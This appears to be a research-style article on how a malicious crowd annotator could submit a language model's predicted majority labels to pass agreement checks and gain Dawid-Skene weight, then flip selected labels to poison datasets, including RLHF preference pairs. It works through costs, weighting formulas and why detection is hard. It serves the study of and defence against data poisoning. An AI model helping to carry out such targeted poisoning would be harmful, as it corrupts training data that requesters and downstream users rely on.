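# Language models as consensus predictors: how malicious annotators could pass as reliable

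## How crowd labels are combined and checked, and the argument that a model can defeat the check

Crowdsourcing is the practice of dividing a large job into many small tasks and paying people to do them, usually strangers on an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. In artificial intelligence, the job is often annotation, in which workers, also called annotators, label items such as photographs, comments or pairs of chatbot answers. The requester, the company or research group that wants the data, then uses the labels to train or evaluate a system. Requesters rarely know the right answers in advance, so they commonly judge a worker by how often that worker agrees with the others. If a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can predict well what most people will answer, a worker can use it to agree with the others without effort. A worker who wanted to corrupt the data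 could use the same predictions to appear reliable.

### Voting, agreement scores and gold questions

People misread items, get tired and disagree over hard cases, so one person's label is unreliable. Requesters therefore buy several labels for each item and combine them into one, a step called aggregation. The number of labels varies widely between datasets. *Attack under Disguise* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) used three public datasets, which average about three labels per item for whether two products are the same, eight for whether a smile is genuine, and twenty for whether a tweet is positive about the company.

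Majority voting, the simplest form of aggregation, keeps the most common label. It works because unrelated mistakes tend to cancel out. If three workers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. With five workers, it is right about 94% of the time. Real gains can be smaller. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI study that trained a model on people's choices between summaries, taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, compared with the roughly 81% expected if mistakes were independent. Some of the shortfall probably comes from pairs of summaries that mislead most labelers.

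A plain vote counts careless and careful workers equally, so many requesters also score the workers. Agreement-based quality control scores each worker by how often their labels match those of other workers or the aggregated label. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of political opinion on Reddit, used such a check. The researchers computed the share of each worker's labels that matched the majority of the seven other people who had labeled the same post. They discarded the work of anyone who scored below 0.25 and collected new labels for those posts. Later batches were open only to workers who had labeled at least 20 posts and scored 0.5 or more. The platform's own filters, which required a 98% approval rate and 1,000 completed tasks, had let the bad workers through because many requesters hesitate to reject poor work for fear of bad reviews.

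The main alternative is to use gold questions, which are items whose answers the requester already knows, mixed in among the ordinary ones. The requester compares a worker's answers with the known ones instead of with other workers' answers. Sets of gold questions tend to be small because they are expensive. An expert has to settle each answer, and the requester then pays workers for labels that add nothing new to the dataset.

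### The Dawid-Skene method

A more refined approach than voting or a simple agreement score comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates when several doctors take a history from the same patient, their records differ, and nobody knows the true facts.

A requester could count each worker's mistakes if it knew the right answers, and could work out the right answers by weighting the votes if it knew how accurate each worker was. Dawid and Skene's method starts without either and alternates between estimating the two. It begins with a rough guess at the labels, often the majority vote, and uses it to calculate how often each worker says "yes" to items that are probably yes and "no" to items that are probably no. It then recalculates how probable each answer is, giving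 more influence to the workers who appear more accurate. The method repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change. Because the provisional labels are probabilities, an item with a 70% chance of being a yes counts as seven-tenths of a yes when the method scores the workers.

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) works through an example in which the method overrules the majority. One item in five belongs to category A and the rest to category B. Two workers vote A and one votes B. The first A-voter picks A for 75% of true A items and 40% of true B items. The second picks A for 65% of true A items and 30% of true B items. The B-voter is more accurate, picking B for 80% of true B items and only 10% of true A items. Multiplying the share of A items by the chance of these three votes on such an item gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975. The same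 product for B is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768, nearly eight times as large, so the method puts the probability of B at 89%. B would have won even if the two categories had been equally common. An attacker would therefore want the method to rate them as accurate, because one trusted vote can outweigh two doubtful ones.

A worker's reliability weight is the influence that a method of this sort gives the worker's vote, based on the worker's estimated accuracy. The method has no access to the true answers, only to an estimate of them made from the workers' own labels, so the weight depends entirely on agreement among workers. Agreement is poor evidence of truth. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that two annotators who always give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question agree perfectly. They add that the method cannot tell true labels from false ones when too many annotators are adversarial,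 though they had seen no sign of adversarial labeling in their own data.

The method also assumes that, once the true label is fixed, one worker's answer carries no information about another's, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies as the key assumption. Workers who copy from the same model violate it because they share the model's mistakes. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, note that the Dawid-Skene method can lose accuracy when its assumptions fail, while majority voting is robust to such failures. Shared mistakes can still change the result of a majority vote, but voting does not then give more weight to the workers who made them.

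### Preference pairs and reward models

Preference judgments are the labels that most directly affect how chatbots behave. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an annotator sees two answers to the same prompt, a preference pair, and picks the better one. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes four steps. First, annotators compare or rank answers. Second, where several people judged the same answers, the developer aggregates their judgments. Third, the developer uses the results to train a reward model, a second model that can score any answer. Fourth, the developer adjusts the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers. A newer technique, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the pairs.

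A reward model usually gives each answer a score, and the gap between two scores sets the predicted probability that a person would pick one answer over the other. Training adjusts the scores so that the picked answers tend to score higher. A flipped label therefore raises the score of the worse answer and lowers that of the better one. Because the reward model also scores answers that no human has judged, the error can affect those scores too.

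Deliberate corruption of training data is called poisoning. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) distinguish attacks that change only the data from attacks that interfere with the training procedure. An annotator can carry out the first kind. According to *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025), the most realistic threat is arguably an annotator who can change the preference label but not the prompt or the answers.

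How much harm such a person could do is less settled. *SAFER* (2025) cites experiments from 2024 in which flipping 0.3% of preference labels was enough to manipulate a model, and others in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data planted a hidden harmful behavior. But *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who adds false pairs to a fixed dataset may need a large number of them. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) explains that attacks are difficult partly because a preference label is only a choice, not a numerical reward, and its effect on the finished model is indirect and hard to predict. The small percentages come from attacks that chose their pairs carefully, and a few random flips would probably be lost among the honest errors.

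A malicious annotator's wrong labels could hide among many honest errors. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and the researchers agreed among themselves on only about 65% of the hardest comparisons. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already found substantial disagreement between labelers who understood the task similarly and were trying to be consistent, and reported that this made quality control harder. Developers have handled such disagreement differently. According to Coyne, in 2022 OpenAI used 75% agreement with its own researchers as a soft cutoff for prospective annotators, while Anthropic did not filter by agreement and banned only a few people whose work was very poor.

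A labeler who judges 200 pairs and matches a colleague on 72% of them disagrees on 56, and chance alone moves that count by about six in either direction. If the labeler deliberately flips ten answers, some of the flips will match the colleague's answers, so the expected number of disagreements rises by only four or five. An agreement score cannot distinguish that increase from chance variation.

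### The argument in five premises

The argument concerns a malicious annotator with little time and a few items to corrupt.

1. A language model predicts the majority label well on most items, without seeing the other workers' votes.
2. It does so at far lower cost than a person who reads each item and thinks about it.
3. Agreement checks turn those predictions into trust: the worker passes the screen and, under a method such as Dawid-Skene, gains a heavier vote.
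4. The worker can spend that trust on chosen items, where a deliberately wrong label now has a better chance of deciding the result.
5. The checks cannot tell this worker from an honest one.

A model in this role is a consensus predictor. The acceptable labels it supplies are camouflage, and the target items are the few whose final label the attacker wants to change. If all five premises hold, the attacker spends nearly all human effort on choosing the targets, reading them closely and deciding which wrong answer will pass as an honest one.

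How useful camouflage is depends on the aggregation method. It doesn't help under plain majority voting with no screening, where Miao and colleagues observe that an attacker may do best to contradict the honest workers every time. With screening, an attacker has to agree with other workers to stay in the pool, though each vote still counts once. Under Dawid-Skene, a worker who always dissents has almost no influence, while one who agrees on most items gains some influence over the remaining items.

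### Three workers who look alike

The first three premises don't require bad intent. They apply to anyone who lets a chatbot do the job. Three kinds of worker can turn in very similar work. The diligent worker reads every item and gives a considered answer. The time-saver pastes the items into a chatbot and submits its answers, to earn the same pay in less time. The poisoner also submits the chatbot's answers for most items, but deliberately enters a wrong label on a handful.

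A table of labels doesn't record annotators' motives, and researchers' terms can obscure them. *Brexit Means Brexit* calls its low scorers "malicious", though by its own account they were labeling at random or by a fixed rule to get through more tasks. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, distinguish more carefully. They call a strategy naive if the worker answers some questions honestly and fills in the rest with noise or a model's output. They consider strategies in which the worker first forms an honest opinion and then reports a distorted version of it closer to malice and mostly impractical. The poisoner's behavior on target items belongs in this second group, because deliberately giving a wrong label requires knowing the right one.

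A diligent worker, a time-saver and a poisoner should leave slightly different patterns of error. The diligent worker's mistakes are mostly their own, whereas the time-saver and the poisoner both repeat the model's. Comparing labels with a model's output might therefore reveal that an annotator used a model, but it would not distinguish the time-saver from the poisoner. Those two differ only on the target items, and a time-saver who occasionally overrules the model produces the same kind of difference. Diligent workers' labels can also drift towards the model's. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an experiment with 410 annotators, people who saw a model's suggestions adopted them so readily that the overall distribution of labels moved towards the model's.

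### Which premises have evidence behind them

The claim that a model predicts other people's answers has been tested directly. On a set of preference pairs, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4's labels carried more information about human labels than one expert's labels carried about another's. The claim that a model saves a worker time seems to hold if the worker submits its answers unread. It fails if the worker checks them, since the suggestions in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* did not make annotators faster.

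Zhang and colleagues also provide evidence on whether agreeing with other workers makes a cheat look reliable. They replaced some of the workers in real datasets with simulated cheats, including some who submitted a model's labels for every question, and measured how well various scores ranked the original workers above the cheats. Simple agreement and Dawid-Skene both performed poorly on the preference pairs, and Dawid-Skene got markedly worse as the share of chatbot users grew. However, the simulated cheats were all just avoiding work, and none was trying to change particular labels.

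The main evidence that malicious workers can exploit the trust they have earned is an attack designed by Miao and colleagues. The malicious workers agree with the honest ones on items they are unlikely to overturn and give wrong labels where the vote is easier to change. The Dawid-Skene method rated these workers as highly reliable, which also supports the fifth premise for that method. But the attack aims to overturn as many items as possible, not particular ones. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) describes an attacker who can choose the targets, but its workers supply numerical values, not categories or preferences.

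No published study appears to have tested the whole scheme, in which a person uses a language model's labels to pass as reliable while deliberately mislabeling selected items. Miao and colleagues assume an attacker who can see the honest workers' labels for some or all of the items, perhaps by eavesdropping on their traffic with the platform. The five-premise argument replaces those stolen labels with a model's guesses, and whether the guesses are good enough is an open question.

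## How well, and how cheaply, a language model predicts the majority answer

Consensus prediction means guessing which label most of the other annotators will give an item, without seeing their votes. It differs from predicting the true answer or one particular person's answer. If an item asks for the capital of Australia, the true answer is Canberra, but most of a small group of annotators may say Sydney and one may say Melbourne. A worker who wants to pass an agreement check should answer Sydney.

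Studies of model labeling often don't measure how well a model predicts the majority answer. An early and much-cited one, *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023), found ChatGPT about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers, at under $0.003 a label. The study treated trained annotators' labels as correct, so its result doesn't show how well ChatGPT predicts the crowd's answers. Where most of the crowd is wrong, a more accurate model will agree with the crowd less.

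Skill at one kind of prediction carries over only partly to another. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists scores on a benchmark with one part for real human preferences and another for objective correctness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chatbot model from 2024, scored 67.3% on preferences and 69.2% on correctness. One of the team's small reward models scored about two points higher on preferences but more than five points higher on correctness.

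Most of the studies below ask a model for its own label and compare it with people's labels. An attacker can more usefully ask the model which answer most annotators would choose.

### Why naming the popular answer beats voting honestly

Suppose five annotators label an item that has two possible answers, and each independently picks the more popular answer 65% of the time. The chance that three, four or five of them pick it is 0.336 + 0.312 + 0.116 = 0.764, so another annotator who always gives the popular answer matches the majority about 76% of the time. An honest sixth annotator, who picks the popular answer only 65% of the time, matches the majority with probability 0.65 × 0.764 + 0.35 × 0.236, or about 58%.

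In the example, the honest voter loses 18 points by reporting a personal opinion, which sometimes differs from the group's. A model outscores the honest voter if it identifies the popular answer more than 65% of the time. At 90%, it matches the majority on 71% of items.

Always giving the popular answer has less advantage over answering honestly when people mostly agree or are almost evenly split. When each person picks the popular answer 90% of the time, a worker who always gives it matches the majority 99% of the time, and an honest sixth voter matches it 89% of the time. When the split is 52 to 48, the rates are 54% and 50%, so neither worker stands out.

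Published human baselines can hide the effect when each rater's own vote helps decide the majority. *SpeechCritic* (2026), which trains a model to judge speech, calls its human reference score mildly optimistic for this reason. The distortion can be large with a small panel. In the 65% example, a member of the five-person panel matches the panel's majority 72% of the time, compared with 58% for the outsider. A fair comparison leaves out the worker's own vote, as the agreement check in *Brexit Means Brexit* did.

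Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, measured something very close to this advantage. They used 555 everyday scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. Each of 555 Americans had rated 50 of the scenarios for appropriateness on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers asked GPT-4.5 to estimate each scenario's average rating, and its estimates were closer than any participant's own ratings. In a second study, GPT-5 came closer than 97.8% of the participants and Gemini 2.5 Pro closer than 98.7%.

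The comparison was uneven because the participants gave their own views while the models predicted the group's. Strimling and colleagues defend it on the ground that a rating of appropriateness is partly an estimate of a shared norm. This difference makes the method attractive to a worker facing an agreement check, which rewards the answers closest to the group's. The models' margin is probably smaller on ordinary crowd tasks, because a vote among three or five people is a less steady target than each scenario's average, which came from about 40 ratings.

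The models also made some large mistakes. GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room 3.0, while people rated it 7.7. Models from different companies tended to err on the same scenarios.

### How closely models match people on ordinary tasks

Three recent studies make it possible to set a model's agreement with people beside people's agreement with each other.

*TaP* (2025) describes a method for generating preference data and compares human and model choices on 300 preference pairs. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) concerns sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users when they shouldn't. Three people labeled 299 examples for sycophancy, and a model graded the same examples.

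*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) is the broadest comparison. It uses yes-or-no labeling tasks from 14 published political science studies, such as deciding whether a text concerns taxes or uses moral rhetoric, with 100 texts for each. The three authors, all doctoral students, independently labeled the texts under the same written rules as 13 models. The models ranged from Mistral 7B, a small one released in 2024, to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, both released in 2026. The authors measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when agreement is no better than chance.

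| Study and material | Model with a person | Person with a person |
|---|---|---|
| *TaP*, 300 preference pairs | about 80%, up to 90% | almost 80% |
| *From Preference Data to Personalization*, 297 examples with three definite labels | 90% | 94% |
| Nakamura and colleagues, seven tasks with higher human agreement | alpha 0.47 to 0.64 | alpha 0.61 |
| Nakamura and colleagues, seven tasks with lower human agreement | alpha 0.29 to 0.44 | alpha 0.28 |

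The sycophancy percentages follow from the paper's counts of unanimous and divided examples. The ranges for the political texts exclude Mistral 7B, which did much worse than the other models.

On these tasks a capable model agrees with a person roughly as well as a second person does. It should agree somewhat better with a majority, because voting cancels some individual quirks. When Nakamura and colleagues compared the models with the majority of the three coders instead of with individual coders, the models' alpha rose by 0.08 on average. The medium-sized and large recent models performed about equally well, so an attacker would gain little from paying for the most expensive one for such tasks.

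The last row needs more caution. The model slightly exceeds the human baseline, but that baseline is only 0.28, which means people barely agreed on the task. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), a critique of using models as judges, cites evidence that a model's correlation with human labels can look artificially high when people are unsure.

Raw percentages can also mislead when one label is rare. In four of the 14 political tasks, fewer than 14% of the labels were "yes". The coders agreed on more than 85% of the texts in those tasks, yet alpha stayed below 0.45. A worker could have matched at least 86% of the labels by answering "no" to everything, without using a model. This shortcut fails on preference pairs if the requester shuffles the order of the two answers, so good agreement on them is better evidence of real prediction.

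Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 crowd workers, who agreed with the doctoral students much less than the models did. But an agreement check on a crowdsourcing platform compares a worker with other crowd workers, so *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) makes the more relevant comparison. It used social media posts about US elections, each labeled by three crowd workers for several kinds of harmful content, and compared the workers' majority label with the models' labels. The models matched the crowd well on clearly defined categories and less well on subjective ones such as satire. Taking a majority vote among models generally improved the match, especially when the models came from different families.

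### Items that divide people

Models match a human coder much less often on texts that other coders disagree about, and average agreement rates hide this drop. Nakamura and colleagues set aside one coder at a time and sorted the texts by whether the other two agreed. On the seven tasks with higher human agreement, the models matched the coder set aside on about 89% of texts when the other two agreed and 66% when they disagreed. On the other seven tasks, the rates were 81% and 65%.

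When two of three coders disagree on a yes-or-no question, the third casts the deciding vote, so those lower figures also show how often the models matched the three-person majority on divided texts. They matched it on about two-thirds of them, where random guessing would have matched half. Agreement with the majority also fell for the sycophancy grader in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, from 93% of 269 unanimous examples to 79% of the divided ones, though there were only 28 of those. The grader flagged every example that the majority called inappropriate agreement, and its only errors were 24 other examples that it flagged wrongly.

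Some of this drop is unavoidable. If three people split two to one, another three might well have split the other way, and there is no way to predict which three will vote. Honest workers face the same uncertainty. If a requester ranks workers by agreement, everyone's score will fall on divided items, so the attacker's score may not look unusual.

Annotators often disagree about conversational data. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. A model acting as judge performed better where human agreement was higher. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 votes on each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended requests. Model scores followed human ratings less closely where the answers were similar in quality or people disagreed about them.

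An attacker would benefit from knowing which items these are, because the model's guesses are least reliable on them. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested whether models can identify them. Their datasets covered hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers, with more than three human labels per item. They compared how well models of 8 billion to 671 billion parameters named the majority label and estimated what share of people would choose it.

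The models predicted majority labels much better than they predicted how much people disagreed. On 1,000 randomly chosen preference items, the best setup with a stated percentage scored 0.74 for majority labels on F1, a 0-to-1 measure that counts both false alarms and misses. The best correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was only 0.23, so the predictions accounted for about 5% of the variation in how divided people were. On hate speech, the best correlation was 0.46.

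Ni and colleagues also collected 200 preference items on which between a third and half of the annotators disagreed with the majority. Someone who knew only that these items were divided could have guessed an even split every time and never been wrong by more than 17 percentage points. The models' average errors ranged from 20 to 29 points, depending on the setup. The models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better.

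Whether reasoning helped depended on the kind of model. Ordinary chat models estimated disagreement better when prompted to reason step by step before answering. On the highly divided items, they did better with such a prompt in 70% of comparisons. But models trained to reason at length about problems with checkable answers beat their ordinary counterparts on those items in only 18% of comparisons, and making them reason for longer rarely brought a clear improvement. Ni and colleagues examined 40 cases closely and found that the reasoning models usually concentrated on the annotation guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary models gave more weight to differences between people.

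Asking a model ten times for the most likely human label and counting the answers usually predicted the majority better than asking it to state a percentage, but the percentage was better for estimating disagreement. An attacker who wants both the likely majority answer and a warning when annotators are closely split would therefore need to ask both questions.

Surveys show a similar pattern. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models predicted the spread of people's answers across 20 datasets. Some questions had factual answers, but the models still had to predict what people had chosen. A score of 100 meant a perfect prediction, and 0 meant one no better than assuming every option was equally popular. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.

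A model can get a modest score for predicting the whole spread of answers and still name the right majority. Suppose people split 80 to 20 between two options. An even guess is wrong by 30 points, and a model that predicts 62 to 38 closes 40% of that gap. The model underestimates the majority by 18 points but still picks the correct side.

Hu and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, improved predictions where most people agreed and worsened them where opinion was spread out. They attributed the worse predictions to tuned models concentrating their predicted answers on too few options. This fault matters less to a worker who needs only the most popular answer than to a researcher who needs the full distribution.

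Disagreement among several models is a more promising sign that human coders will disagree. Nakamura and colleagues measured disagreement among their 13 models on a scale from 0, when all gave the same label, to 0.5, when they were evenly divided. On the tasks with higher human agreement, the average was 0.075 for texts on which the coders were unanimous and 0.250 for texts that divided them, close to the 0.26 that two dissenting models out of 13 would give. Running one model repeatedly was less dependable. The open model GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once in ten runs on 41% of the texts that divided the coders and 11% of the others, but Gemma 3 12B did so on only 3% and 2%.

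*Beyond Demographics* (2025) found that specially trained models predicted divided ratings better when given annotators' personal attributes and identifiers. An ordinary crowd worker is unlikely to have this information about other workers, let alone enough of their past labels to train a model.

### Unusual guidelines, specialist tasks and particular groups

A model may also fail on items that people find easy, because it applies a different rule. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested nine models on datasets that define toxicity differently. A gaming dataset may count any disruptive behavior as toxic, while a hate speech dataset requires an attack on someone's identity. The researchers first gave each model only the name of the task, then added the official definition, examples, or both. They also used software to search for better prompts. These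 changes corrected only 34.8% of the original errors, and errors made with high confidence were especially persistent.

Casanova and colleagues also deliberately gave the models the wrong definition. The models' labels shifted, but their stated confidence did not fall. An attacker who pastes in the requester's guidelines therefore cannot rely on the model to follow them, and cannot use its stated confidence to decide which answers to check by hand.

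An attacker could first test a model cheaply by asking it to explain toxicity in its own words and measuring how similar the explanation is to the dataset's definition. When the researchers did this, models with closer explanations tended to label that dataset more accurately, with a partial correlation of 0.41 across 54 combinations of model and dataset. The test would help in choosing a model, but it would leave many individual errors undetected.

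All these errors are measured against the datasets' published labels. If crowd workers skim the guidelines and use the everyday meaning of "toxic", they may make the same mistakes as the model. The model would then predict the crowd's answers well despite applying the requester's definition poorly.

Clearer instructions can help a capable model. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one of their hardest tasks, deciding whether Cold War policy documents focus on an adversary's politics or its military. Agreement among the three coders rose from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models scored between 0.54 and 0.64. Two small models got worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were harder for them to apply. The choice of model matters more for specialist work than for simple labeling.

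Some specialist judgments also depend on evidence outside the item. Liu and colleagues required their human annotators to use a search engine when checking facts and to have code run when judging whether it worked. A chatbot asked a single question without those tools would probably be worse at predicting the answers of annotators who had done the checks.

*LLMAdBench* (2026) tested eight models on human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, with ties allowed. The models agreed with each other about 70% of the time, but their majority vote matched the human choice on only 48% to 50% of items, compared with a third for random guessing among the three options. A smaller model trained on human preferences did better than the vote of all eight. An item can therefore look easy because models agree on it, when they only share a preference that people lack.

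Accuracy also depends on who the annotators are. Hu and colleagues found that models were least accurate at predicting the answers of religious and ideological groups. If a requester recruits from one such group, a model's guess about the general public may not match the group's majority answer. A worker from that group might match it more often by answering honestly.

### What the guesses cost

Providers usually charge by the token, a unit of text that is often part of a word. At a hypothetical list price of $2 per million input tokens, a preference pair of 1,500 tokens, including the prompt and both answers, would cost $0.003 to read, or $3 for 1,000 pairs. A one-letter reply adds almost nothing. If the model writes out 500 tokens of reasoning at $10 per million, the cost per pair rises to $0.008. Asking ten times for a one-letter answer, as in the method that Ni and colleagues found better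 for majority labels, would cost about $0.03 a pair.

Human time is far more expensive. At two minutes each, judging 1,000 pairs by hand takes more than 33 hours, while judging only 50 takes 100 minutes. If a worker values an hour at $15, judging only 50 reduces the labor cost from $500 to $25, and even the method with ten questions per pair adds only about $30.

The 100 minutes doesn't include the time to move text between the platform and the chatbot. Copying by hand, at ten seconds for each of the other 950 pairs, adds 158 minutes. The total is then 258 minutes, still 87% less than the original 2,000. A script could remove most of the copying, but the worker would have to write or obtain one that works on the platform.

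The shortcut saves less time on shorter tasks. Nakamura and colleagues' crowd workers took a median of 12.8 minutes to complete a survey with 20 texts, or at most 38 seconds per text. At that pace, judging 1,000 texts by hand would take 640 minutes. Judging 50 and copying the rest would take about 190 minutes, or 70% less. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting, which would have made the shortcut slower.

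Attackers save this time only if they submit the model's answers unread and already know which 50 pairs to judge. Skimming all 1,000 pairs to find them, at 20 seconds each, would take another 333 minutes, more than three times as long as judging those 50.

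## How predicted agreement becomes a reliability weight

On many tasks, a worker who submits a model's answers without reading them can agree with other people about as often as another person would. According to the third premise, the requester's checks count this agreement as a reason to trust the worker. A weighted method expresses that trust as a number, so we can calculate how much the worker gains and how many honest votes it can override.

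### The weight and why independent errors justify it

For items with two possible answers, a worker with estimated accuracy *a* gets the weight

ln(*a* / (1 − *a*))

where ln is the natural logarithm. The fraction inside the brackets is the odds that the worker is right. A worker who is right 75% of the time has odds of three to one and a weight of 1.10. At 50% the weight is zero, because coin flips carry no information. Below 50% it is negative, so the vote counts towards the other answer. The method adds up the weights behind each answer and picks the answer with the larger total.

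The formula comes from multiplying odds. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely before anyone votes. The 75% worker is three times as likely to say yes when the true answer is yes as when it is no, so a "yes" from this worker makes the odds three to one. If a second worker of the same accuracy also says yes, and the two make their mistakes independently, the odds become 3 × 3 = 9 to one. Adding the logarithms of odds is equivalent to multiplying the odds, so the weights can be summed. The multiplication is valid only when the errors are independent. If the second worker had copied the first, the odds should have stayed at three to one, but the formula would still have put them at nine to one.

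In *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013), Berend and Kontorovich credit Nitzan and Paroush with proving in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors when the accuracies are known, the two answers are equally likely, and the errors are independent. They regard only independence as a serious restriction, since a requester can easily estimate from the data how common each answer is. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) also gives the same weight as the best one for two-option votes.

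The Dawid-Skene method leads to this formula too. Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, consider a simplified version in which each worker is equally accurate on both answers. When the answers are equally common and the accuracies are known, the best decision is a vote with these weights. In practice, the method must estimate the accuracies from agreement.

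### A worker who corrupts one label in twenty

Suppose a model matches the accepted label 85% of the time, a hypothetical but reasonable rate for tasks on which people mostly agree. The attacker submits the model's answers on 95% of items and deliberately wrong answers on the other 5%. If none of the wrong answers is accepted, the attacker's apparent accuracy is 0.95 × 0.85 = 80.75%, which gives a weight of 1.43. If the attacker had submitted only the model's answers, the weight would have been 1.73.

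Suppose the attacker and two honest workers label a target item, and both honest workers give the right answer. If the honest workers are each 75% accurate, their votes weigh 1.10 apiece, and the total of 2.20 is enough to outvote the attacker. If they are each 65% accurate, their votes weigh only 0.62 apiece, and the attacker outvotes their total of 1.24. The attacker wins when the honest workers' accuracy is below about 67%. Under a simple majority vote, the two honest workers would win at any accuracy.

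The attacker wins only narrowly at 65%. With only the two honest votes, the method would give the right answer a probability of 78%. The attacker's vote reduces this to 45%, so the wrong answer becomes the accepted label at 55%. A requester who trains on the probabilities themselves, which *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) calls soft labels, would at least keep a record that the item was nearly a tie.

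The next table repeats the calculation for other models, always with 5% of the labels corrupted. The attacker outvotes two honest workers if their accuracy is below the value in the last column.

| Model matches accepted label | Attacker's apparent accuracy | Attacker's weight | Break-even honest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 66.5% | 0.69 | 58% |
| 80% | 76% | 1.15 | 64% |
| 85% | 80.75% | 1.43 | 67% |
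| 90% | 85.5% | 1.77 | 71% |
| 95% | 90.25% | 2.23 | 75% |

In every row, the honest workers have to be clearly less accurate than the attacker appears to be. A very accurate model isn't enough if the task is so easy that people are very accurate too. The attacker gains most when people are inconsistent but the popular answer is still predictable. If honest workers pick that answer 65% of the time and a model predicts it 90% of the time, the attacker's weight of 1.77 is almost as much as the weight of three honest workers combined.

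Real crowds are sometimes too accurate for this to work. *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) reports an average worker reliability of about 0.79 in a product-matching dataset and 0.80 in a tweet-sentiment dataset. Two workers with 79% accuracy have a combined weight of 2.65. To outvote them, the attacker would need an apparent accuracy of 93%, and the model would have to match the accepted label on about 98% of the items the attacker leaves alone. The requirement would be lower on an item labeled by two of the weaker workers.

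The full Dawid-Skene method estimates a separate accuracy for each true answer, which slightly penalizes an attacker whose wrong labels all go in one direction. Suppose half the items are truly "yes" and every corrupted label turns a "yes" into a "no". The attacker's accuracy falls to 76.5% on the "yes" items and stays at 85% on the others. A "no" from the attacker then has a weight of ln(0.85 / 0.235) = 1.29 instead of 1.43, which still outweighs two workers who are each 65% accurate. With preference pairs, this small protection exists only if the order of the answers is fixed. When the requester shuffles it, the attacker's preferred answer comes first about half the time, so the errors spread evenly over both labels.

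More fundamentally, both versions are flawed because they apply the attacker's average accuracy to target items, which were chosen as exceptions. The attacker is 80.75% accurate overall but always wrong on those items. Tahmasebian and colleagues give this as the reason Dawid-Skene did worse against targeted attacks than against general ones in their simulations.

### Why ten wrong labels in 200 are hard to see

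Over 200 labels, a worker who submits only the model's answers can expect 170 matches with the accepted labels. An attacker who corrupts ten of those answers can expect 161.5 matches, which lowers the agreement rate by 4.25 percentage points.

An observed rate also varies by chance. The usual measure is the standard error, which is the square root of *a*(1 − *a*)/*m* for a worker who has submitted *m* labels. Berend and Kontorovich use the same expression as an upper limit on the average error of an estimated accuracy. For a rate of 85% over 200 labels, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, or five labels, so the corruption lowers the score by only 1.7 standard errors.

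Suppose the requester somehow knew to expect a rate of 85% and flagged anyone with 161 or fewer matches. This rule would catch the attacker about half the time, but it would also flag about one in twenty workers who had the same 85% rate and had corrupted nothing. In a pool of 176 such workers, the size of the product-matching crowd, it would wrongly flag about eight.

More labels improve detection, but slowly. To catch the attacker four times in five with the same rate of false alarms, the requester would need about 430 labels from that one worker. If the attacker corrupts only 1% of the labels, the number rises to roughly 11,000, because cutting the difference to a fifth multiplies the necessary sample by about 25. Tahmasebian and colleagues report averages of 141 labels per worker for the product dataset and 235 for the tweets.

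These calculations favor the requester because they use a baseline the requester doesn't know, the 85% this worker would have scored without cheating. The requester can't see the 4.25-point drop and can only compare the resulting score of about 81% with other workers' scores. If honest workers match 75% of the accepted labels, the attacker looks like one of the better workers, and if the crowd averages 79% or 80%, the score looks ordinary.

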